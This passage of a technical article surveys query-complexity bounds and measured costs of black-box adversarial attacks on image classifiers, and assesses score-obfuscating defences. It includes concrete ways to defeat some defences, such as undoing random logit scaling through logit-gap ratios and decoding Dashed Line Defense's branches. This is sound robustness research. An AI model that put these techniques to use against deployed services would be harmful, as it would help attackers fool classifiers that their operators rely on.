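This procedure can fail if two crossings are too close together to tell apart. Daniely and Granot (2021), in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, give a polynomial-time algorithm that copies a network with one hidden layer exactly, under mild assumptions that exclude unlucky coincidences between units. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* needs no such assumptions, but its copy is accurate only on average over Gaussian inputs. Unlike the exact copy, this one could leave out a unit that activates only beyond a hyperplane 10 standard deviations from the origin, because such a unit affects about one Gaussian input in 10^23.

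Being able to choose the queries also matters. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* cites earlier lower bounds for learning from random labelled examples, which suggest that someone who only observes a service's traffic can't learn these networks as efficiently.

A network with only one hidden layer can't have hidden regions, because every fold extends through the whole input space. A network with two hidden layers can be a corner network. An exact copy must include the corner network's cone, which takes about 2^d queries to find, so no algorithm can copy every network with two hidden layers exactly in a polynomial number of queries. Jagielski and colleagues' lower bound for model extraction uses similar regions.

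Daniely and Granot prove that many networks with two hidden layers are nevertheless easy to copy. Their algorithm learns most networks whose first hidden layer is smaller than both the input and the second hidden layer. The corner network for a small colour image meets neither condition, because its first hidden layer has 6,144 units, while its input has 3,072 coordinates and its second hidden layer has one unit.

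A copy with a small average error may be useless to the attacker. For the family of corner networks, the constant function γ is a nearly perfect copy on average, and the attacker can write it down after one query. But it has no adversarial examples, so the attacker learns nothing about the real network by attacking it.

### Attackers who never miss

Ashtiani and colleagues count queries for a much more demanding attack. The attacker receives n inputs and can query a classifier from a known family for labels. They must find an adversarial example for every input that has one. An attacker is perfect if they succeed for every classifier in the family and every set of inputs. Głuch and Urbanke contrast this with their own definition, which only requires finding half of what a white-box attacker could find.

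The certifier in the same paper has the easier task of estimating only the share of inputs that are misclassified or vulnerable. Suppose the classifier is a straight line in the plane and the attacker may move an input by an ℓ1 distance of up to 1. As in the axis search, querying the input and the four corners of the diamond of allowed inputs is enough to tell whether the line cuts the diamond, so each input takes five queries. To estimate the share to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, the certifier needs about 740 random inputs, or 3,700 queries. In 3,072 dimensions, there are 6,144 corners, so the total rises to about 4.5 million.

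With Euclidean distance, no finite number of queries is always enough, because the line might barely touch the circle or barely miss it. Ashtiani and colleagues therefore let the certifier give either answer when the nearest change of label is at a distance between 1 and 1 + γ, where γ is a tolerance, not the margin. The certifier can then query the corners of a polygon that fits between the circles of radius 1 and 1 + γ. For γ = 0.01, 23 corners are enough.

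In 3,072 dimensions, the points would have to surround a ball. For γ = 0.1, this takes at least 10^1,167 points, as in the Euclidean attacks on convex classes. A certifier who can also query far from x can avoid this by using Lowd and Meek's line searches.

The corners of the diamond are a witness set, a fixed set of points whose labels show, for every classifier in the family, whether x is vulnerable. Ashtiani and colleagues prove that a finite witness set exists if only finitely many smallest regions within the allowed distance can have a different label from x, because the certifier can then pick one point from each. For the label versions of the corner networks, each of the 2^d corners can be such a region, so the witness set has about 2^d points. For a family in which each classifier changes its label at a single point of the plane, no finite witness set exists, even with a tolerance.

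If a perfect attacker chooses all their queries in advance, those queries form a witness set. If a vulnerable and a safe classifier gave the same labels on all of them, the attacker couldn't give the right answer for both. So few queries can be enough for a perfect, non-adaptive attack only if every input has a small witness set, which is the condition that excludes hidden regions here.

### From a perfect attacker to a robust learner

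Ashtiani and colleagues' main theorem on attackers shows that a perfect attack that needs few queries would also help a defender learn. The theorem assumes that some classifier in the family labels the data correctly and has no adversarial examples near the data. The attacker must be perfect, make at most a constant number of queries per input, and query only points within the allowed distance of the inputs.

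The learner starts with a labelled sample and works out which queries the attacker would make against h. They can do this without knowing or querying h, because every query lies within the allowed distance of some sample input, and h gives every point within that distance the same label as the input.

Next, the learner looks for a classifier in the family that gives the same labels on all these points. If the attacker attacks this classifier, they receive the same answers as before, so they make the same queries and report finding nothing. Because the attacker is perfect, the classifier has no adversarial examples near the sample. The learner has made it robust by ordinary fitting, on a sample at most C + 1 times as large, or at most 21,000 labelled points for C = 20 and 1,000 inputs.

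The classifier must also be robust on new inputs. To prove that it is, Ashtiani and colleagues assume that the family has a proper compression scheme. Such a scheme keeps a few labelled points and uses them to rebuild a classifier in the family that fits the rest. The number of points it keeps is about the VC dimension times the logarithm of the sample size. If a kept point is one of the attacker's queries, the scheme can instead store the original input and the query's position in the list. The position takes 5 bits for C = 20. A small part of the original sample then determines the classifier, which limits overfitting.

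To be accurate and robust on all but a share ε of inputs, the learner needs on the order of

t log² t labelled inputs, where t = (VC dimension)/ε².

The best general method known when the paper appeared can need a number of queries exponential in the VC dimension. Many natural families have a proper compression scheme, but it was an open problem whether all families with a finite VC dimension have one.

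The theorem also implies that if a family has a proper compression scheme but learning it robustly takes more data than this, no perfect attacker can succeed with a constant number of queries per input while querying only points within the allowed distance. Ashtiani and colleagues conclude that if robust learning is hard, finding adversarial examples will be hard. The theorem supports only a weaker claim, because it doesn't rule out an attacker who misses one adversarial example in a thousand, fails on a few unusual classifiers or queries points far from the inputs.

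Easy robust learning doesn't guarantee that an attack needs few queries either. Suppose a family contains a classifier that always outputs "cat" and every classifier that outputs "dog" at exactly one point. If some classifier in this family is robust on the data, the one that always outputs "cat" is too, so a learner can choose it without seeing any examples. But an attacker may have to find the single "dog" point, and no finite number of queries guarantees finding it.

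## Do the bounds restrict attacks on trained networks?

No proof so far rules out a trained network with one hidden point that it classifies as "dog" and that no attacker will ever find. But in recent tests on ordinary image classifiers, attackers who could see the models' scores nearly always succeeded, usually within a few hundred queries.

### What attacks cost

*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) ran five score-based attacks on 1,000 images per network. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 13 brightness levels) and make up to 10,000 queries per image. The table gives the success rate and the average number of queries in successful attacks.

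| Attack | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 100%, 115 queries | 100%, 74 queries |
| SignHunter | 100%, 213 | 100%, 314 |
| Bandits (the improved attack of Ilyas and colleagues) | 100%, 213 | 99.6%, 428 |
| NES | 99.5%, 347 | 99.3%, 1,406 |
| ZO-signSGD (follows the signs of an estimated gradient) | 94.6%, 371 | 79.2%, 1,615 |

Square Attack searches at random instead of estimating a gradient. It covers the image with stripes that change every colour value by the full 0.05, then repaints randomly placed squares. It keeps each change that narrows the gap between the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class.

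Other measurements are similar. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* reports that Square Attack, limited to 1,000 queries, fooled a ResNet-50 on 99.5% of images, after 134 queries on average, and a vision transformer on 97.9%. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) allowed 2,500 queries, and the attack fooled a WideResNet-50 on 98.4% of images but a MaxViT-T, a newer transformer-based network, on only 84.9%. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) suggests that Square Attack does worse on transformers because its starting pattern suits them less well.

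An attacker who sees only labels usually starts from a misclassified input far from the original and moves closer. HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT do this by following the decision boundary. Suppose the boundary lies at distance 9 from the original in the current direction. In Sign-OPT, the attacker changes the direction slightly and queries the point at distance 9 in the new direction. If the network misclassifies that point, the boundary is closer in the new direction, so one label shows whether the change helped.

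This works almost as well as measuring slopes exactly. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) proves that after q such queries, the average squared similarity between the estimated and true gradients is

(2(q − 1)/π + 1)/d.

(The gradient here is of the distance to the boundary.) For q = 200 and d = 3,072, this is 0.042, while 200 exact slopes would give 0.065. The attacker therefore needs only about 1.6 times as many queries as with exact slopes to reach the same accuracy, plus some to locate the boundary.

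*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) reports the distance between original images and the adversarial examples that SurFree, another label-only attack, finds against an ImageNet vision transformer. Some queries count double, so a total of 1,000 means between 500 and 1,000 queries. The median Euclidean distance was 9.3 at a total of 1,000, 3.9 at 5,000 and 2.5 at 15,000. Label-only attacks therefore take thousands of queries, while the best score-based attacks take dozens or hundreds.

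These attacks can also avoid searching every input dimension. The reinforcement-learning attack finds its perturbations for ImageNet on a 32 by 32 grid and enlarges them to the size of the image. For a 224 by 224 image, it therefore chooses 3,072 values instead of 150,528. It needs more queries than Square Attack on average, but fewer on the 5% of images that are hardest for each attack.

### The bounds beside the measurements

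The table compares each bound with the closest measurement. The bounds are calculated for a small colour image (d = 3,072) unless the row mentions ImageNet (d = 150,528). In the last column, "none" means that the studies discussed here include no comparable measurement on trained networks.

| Bound | What it assumes | Do trained networks meet it? | Queries required | Queries measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
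| Secret cone (Lr/γ = 2) | Only answers in a tiny region reveal where it is | Not in these tests | 10^925 | 115 |
| Convex detected class, Euclidean distance, ImageNet | The hardest convex class | Nothing suggests it | 10^2,451 | Thousands |
| Unknown training run, 95% accuracy | Adversarial examples rarely transfer | Often not | At most 3 | 0 for a transferred rule |
| The same, with queries only near the data | The same, and the service rejects unusual inputs | Often not | At most 18 | 0 for a transferred rule |
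| Nearest neighbours | Stored examples on two lines | No | Proportional to the number of examples | None |
| Random cap | All errors lie in one cap of a sphere | No | 3 | None |
| Random cells | The defender divides the input space at random | Only with this defence | Below 1 | None |
| All gradient signs | Answers only count correct signs, and the attacker needs all of them | No | 265, or 8,750 on ImageNet | 213, or 314 on ImageNet |
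| Gradient in any direction, similarity 0.1, ImageNet | The attacker can't tell which directions are promising | No, but NES ignores this information | 1,505 | 1,406 for NES, 74 for Square Attack |
| Bits per answer (ten 32-bit probabilities) | Only one of 2^3,072 perturbations works | No | 9 | 115 |
| Planted signature check | Someone built the check into the network | Not after ordinary training | More than any polynomial | None |

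The exponential bounds are the least relevant to these attacks. For the convex class, the table treats SurFree's median distances as if they came from one image. Suppose an attacker has a misclassified input at distance 9.3 and the nearest such input is at 2.5. For the hardest convex class, finding one any closer than 9.3 could take 10^2,451 queries, but SurFree reached 2.5 with 15,000 queries.

The bounds for an unknown training run are closer to a real attacker's situation, but they are tiny, and adversarial examples often transfer between networks, which makes even those few queries unnecessary. The bound of 18 queries is within a factor of ten of Square Attack's 115, but it applies to fooling the network on a large share of inputs, not on one image.

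SignHunter averages 213 queries on CIFAR-10, which is below the theorem's lower bound of 265. On ImageNet, its average is 1/28 of the bound. These results don't contradict the theorem, because neither of the theorem's assumptions holds for SignHunter.

The bound for a gradient that could point in any direction comes closest to describing a real attack. NES chooses its directions at random, so k measurements give an estimate whose squared similarity to the true gradient averages about k/d, whatever that gradient is. At d = 150,528, the 1,406 queries NES uses on average correspond to a similarity of about 0.1, if the gradient changes little during the attack.

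A rough calculation suggests that the attacker needs about 2,500 measurements. Changing every colour value by 0.05 moves an ImageNet image a Euclidean distance of 19.4, nearly eight times SurFree's median of 2.5. If the score is roughly linear, the attacker then needs a similarity of about 2.5/19.4 = 0.13, which takes about that many measurements. This estimate combines results from different networks, and the nearest adversarial examples may be closer than SurFree found, but it is within a factor of two of what NES needs. The bound limits attacks that ignore the structure of images, but Square Attack uses that structure and needs only 74 queries.

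A substitute network can save even more queries. Reaching a similarity of 0.3 from random directions would take about 21,000 queries on ImageNet, according to the formula for labels. If the substitute's gradient already has that similarity, the attacker can reach it without querying the target.

### Do trained networks hide their adversarial examples?

The exponential bounds require that the region containing or revealing the adversarial examples be tiny, and that answers to queries outside it not depend on its location. Tests of defences provide evidence on both conditions, because some defences scramble the network's scores without changing the network itself.

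In random logit scaling, the service multiplies all the network's logits (its raw class scores) by the same random positive number, which leaves the order of the classes, and so the label, unchanged. Dashtbani and colleagues drew a new number between 0.5 and 1,000 for every query. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, the success rate of the SignHunter attack fell from 100% to 21%, and that of the Bandits attack from 99.6% to 28%. The scaling didn't change which inputs were adversarial, so the attacks must have been using the original scores to find them. In a network with a secret cone, scrambling the flat part of the score would have made little difference.

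The results with scrambled scores also give an idea of how common adversarial examples are. Square Attack still fooled the ResNet-50 on 48.5% of images, after 14 queries on average. If these successes were mostly luck, roughly one in 14 of the perturbations it tried worked on many images. This estimate applies to Square Attack's stripes and squares, not to uniformly random perturbations, and the scrambled scores may still have helped the attack a little.

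Fu and colleagues tested an undefended WideResNet-50 against a version of Square Attack that often ignores the network's scores. This version uses simulated annealing, so it sometimes accepts changes that increase the gap between the top two scores. At the start, it accepts an increase of 1 with probability 0.96. It still fooled the network on 41.9% of images within 2,500 queries. A search this crude would not find a region that fills an exponentially small share of the inputs it tries.

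Unstructured noise gives a less definite answer. When Fu and colleagues added one sample of Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each of 1,000 correctly classified images, the WideResNet-50 misclassified 2.6% of them and the MaxViT-T misclassified 1.4%. This noise moves an image a Euclidean distance of about 3.9. But the errors may all come from a few images very close to the boundary. For most images, adversarial examples could still make up a tiny share of the ball, and attackers find them with help from the scores and the structure of images.

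So trained image classifiers generally don't meet both conditions, at least with accurate scores and perturbations this large. The tests don't rule out additional hidden regions, because an attacker who finds an easy adversarial example stops without learning whether a hidden one exists nearby.

### When defences make attacks fail

Several defences make score-based attacks fail by changing the model's answers. If a defence leaves the label unchanged, an attacker can ignore the scores and use a label-only attack, so the defence can't raise the number of queries above what that attack needs. Dashtbani et al. and Fu et al. both acknowledge that their defences don't stop label-only attacks.

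The table gives success rates for Square Attack when it can change each colour value by at most 0.05. The last column gives the rate for the more successful of the adaptive versions tested, which take the defence into account.

| Defence | Network and query limit | No defence | Plain attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random input noise | CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, 10,000 | 100% | 89.8% | 82.7%, averaging |
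| Random logit scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, 10,000 | 100% | 43.1% | 42.5%, averaging |
| AAA-sine | CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, 10,000 | 100% | 45.8% | 81.4%, reversing direction |
| Dashed Line Defense | ImageNet WideResNet-50, 2,500 | 98.4% | 27.7% | 39.1%, simulated annealing |
| Gradient confusion | ImageNet ViT-B/16, 1,000 | 97.9% | 33.8% | 30.1%, reversing direction |

In three of the five rows, the adaptive attack did worse than the plain one. Averaging ten answers for each input leaves the attacker with a tenth as many different inputs to try. Dashtbani and colleagues report that averaging more answers raises the success rate, but the attacker in that comparison also gets more queries. With the same total, the plain attack was at least as successful. (They used different random samples of images for the two tests, so small differences don't mean much.)

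An attacker can undo random logit scaling without averaging. In the threat model of Dashtbani and colleagues, the service returns the scaled logits. If the top three logits are 9, 6 and 3, scaling by 2 gives 18, 12 and 6. The gap between the first and second, divided by the gap between the first and third, is 0.5 before and after scaling, and would be the same for any other scale. This ratio reaches zero exactly when the top two classes tie, so the attacker can minimize it instead of the original gap, with no extra queries. This conclusion comes from calculation and has not been tested in an attack. Dashtbani and colleagues claim no guarantee for their defence.

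Rounding can remove information that an attacker can't recover by taking ratios. If the top class has a probability of 0.99999, a service that rounds to four decimal places returns 1.0000 for it and 0.0000 for every other class. The scores then don't change until the image gets closer to the boundary. Large scaling factors have the same effect when the service returns probabilities, because they push the top probability close to 1. The attacker can still use labels. None of these three defence papers tests rounding by itself.

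AAA-sine changes the scores so that the reported gap sometimes rises when the true gap falls, and an attacker who accepts only decreases gets stuck. Dashtbani and colleagues' attack reverses direction after ten unsuccessful steps, which raises its success rate from 45.8% to 81.4% and the average number of queries in successful attacks from 115 to 2,946. The defence increases the number of queries an attack needs, but a test with the plain attack would greatly overstate the network's robustness.

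### A theorem about one attack

Dashed Line Defense has a theorem that allows the attacker unlimited queries. In the main experiments, the defense divides the range of gaps between the top two logits into intervals of length 6, each with a lower and an upper branch. For example, the service reports a true gap of 9 as 6.9 on the lower branch and 9.9 on the upper one. On the lower branch, the reported gap rises as the true gap falls, so an attacker who accepts only changes that reduce the reported gap gets stuck there.

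Fu and colleagues prove their theorem for a version that chooses the branch at random for each query, with probability p for the upper one. If the gap starts at τ or more and no step changes it by more than ε, the attacker succeeds with probability at most

p^⌊(τ − ε)/ε⌋.

For τ = 6, ε = 0.5 and p = 1/2, this is 1 in 2,048. Yet Square Attack beat the random version on 29.8% of the WideResNet-50 images, so the assumptions must fail for many of them, either because the gap starts below 6 or because some steps change it by more than 2.

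The theorem covers only an attacker who accepts an input when the reported gap falls, so it isn't a query lower bound. Fu and colleagues describe an attack on the random version, in which the attacker repeats a query until both possible answers have appeared. When p = 1/2, this takes three queries on average, as with waiting for a fair coin to show both heads and tails, and not five as they say. They recommend the version with fixed branches because it always gives the same answer to the same query.

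But an attacker who knows the two settings can decode a single answer from either version. For true gaps between 6 and 12, the lower branch produces values up to 7.8 and the upper branch produces values from 7.8 up. An answer of 6.9 must therefore come from the lower branch and an answer of 9.9 from the upper one, and both correspond to a true gap of 9. Fu and colleagues did not test an attack that decodes answers this way. Decoding needs no extra queries, so an attack on the defended network needs as many queries as one on the undefended network. The theorem still holds, because it assumes an attacker who doesn't decode the answers.

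A service can also compare new queries with earlier ones and block an account that appears to be searching around one image. Even a small lower bound on queries could then be useful, because a service that recognizes the attack might block the attacker before they reach the bound. However, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, report that Blacklight, a defence of this kind, detected none of their label-only attacks. This tested one attack against one detector, so it doesn't prove that detection is impossible or support a guarantee that it works.

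### Gradient confusion

Gradient confusion, the defence in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, chooses false scores more deliberately. For each input, the service uses the network's weights to calculate how the true gap changes, then looks for nearby probabilities that keep the same top class but whose gap changes in a different direction. The answers aren't random, so repeating a query reveals nothing new.

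On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, with a limit of 1,000 queries, the defence lowered Square Attack's success rate from 99.4% to 30.7% and SignHunter's from 99.0% to 14.5%. When changes to the image were limited to a Euclidean size of 1, Square Attack's rate fell from 87.8% to 4.2%. Accuracy on unmodified images didn't change, but calculating an answer took about 15% longer. On ImageNet, the defence's absolute changes to the probabilities added up to 0.58 on average, compared with 0.11 to 0.33 for the other four defences measured. A customer who needs accurate probabilities might find changes that large unacceptable.

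The adaptive tests are weak evidence for this defence. On the vision transformer, the attack that averages ten answers succeeded on 24.0% of images and the one that reverses direction succeeded on 30.1%, while the plain attack succeeded on 33.8%. Averaging only wasted queries, because the defence always gives the same answer to the same query. The paper reports 30.1% as the worst case, but an attacker can also choose the plain attack, so the figure should be 33.8%. That is still lower than the 40.5% for AAA-sine. The paper doesn't report a label-only attack or one that tries to reconstruct the true scores from the false ones.

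The paper's two theorems don't give a minimum number of queries either. For an attack that estimates gradients, one theorem gives an upper bound on the sum of the average gradient size and a term for how well the true and false gradients agree. This limits how slowly the attack can progress, and raising the limit doesn't prove that any attack becomes slower. Fu and colleagues criticize an earlier analysis of random input noise for the same flaw, proving upper bounds where lower bounds are needed. In the version that always returns false scores, the term for the gradient's size disappears from the inequality.

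The other theorem concerns an attacker who tries a random direction and keeps the step if the score improves. For very small steps, the false scores mislead the attacker with probability θ/π, where θ is the angle between the true and false gradients. In a test on ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle stayed between 25° and 28°, so about 15% of the attacker's decisions would be wrong. For larger steps, the bound may guarantee nothing, because it subtracts a correction that grows with the step size times the dimension.

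When the false gradient is 27° from the true one, an attacker who follows it still makes 89% as much progress per step. So the angles alone probably don't explain why Square Attack's success rate fell by two thirds. Square Attack makes large changes, and the false scores may misdirect it in ways that a calculation for tiny steps doesn't capture.

### What a failed attack means

It is reasonable to ignore the worst-case bounds when estimating how many queries an attack will need. They allow for 10^925 queries where Square Attack needs 115, and their assumptions don't describe the networks in these tests. A company that used them to set each customer's query limit would give attackers far too many queries. Measured attacks are a better guide, although a later attack may need fewer queries.

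But the bounds also explain why a failed attack is poor evidence of robustness. Gradient confusion leaves every label unchanged, so the network has the same adversarial examples with and without it. A tester who ran only Square Attack on the CIFAR-10 network would fail on 0.6% of images without the defence and on 69.3% with it. The tester might take the second figure as the share of robust images, but nearly all of those images have adversarial examples.

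A weak search can make even an undefended network look fairly robust. On one such network, a WideResNet-50, plain Square Attack left 1.6% of images correctly classified, while the simulated-annealing version left 58.1%.

Adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples as well as ordinary images, is different because it changes the classifier itself. *RobustBlack* (2024) compares two black-box attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one, with a limit of 4/255 on the change to each colour value. Both attacks did worse on the adversarially trained network, even with four times the usual number of queries, and the paper concludes that a limited number of queries doesn't explain the difference. The experiment makes it less likely that the attacks were only slightly short of queries, but it doesn't rule out adversarial examples in hidden regions,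 because four times as many queries would hardly help to find them. To tell whether the network has fewer adversarial examples or only better hidden ones, a tester needs to attack it using its weights, or prove that none exist within the allowed distance.
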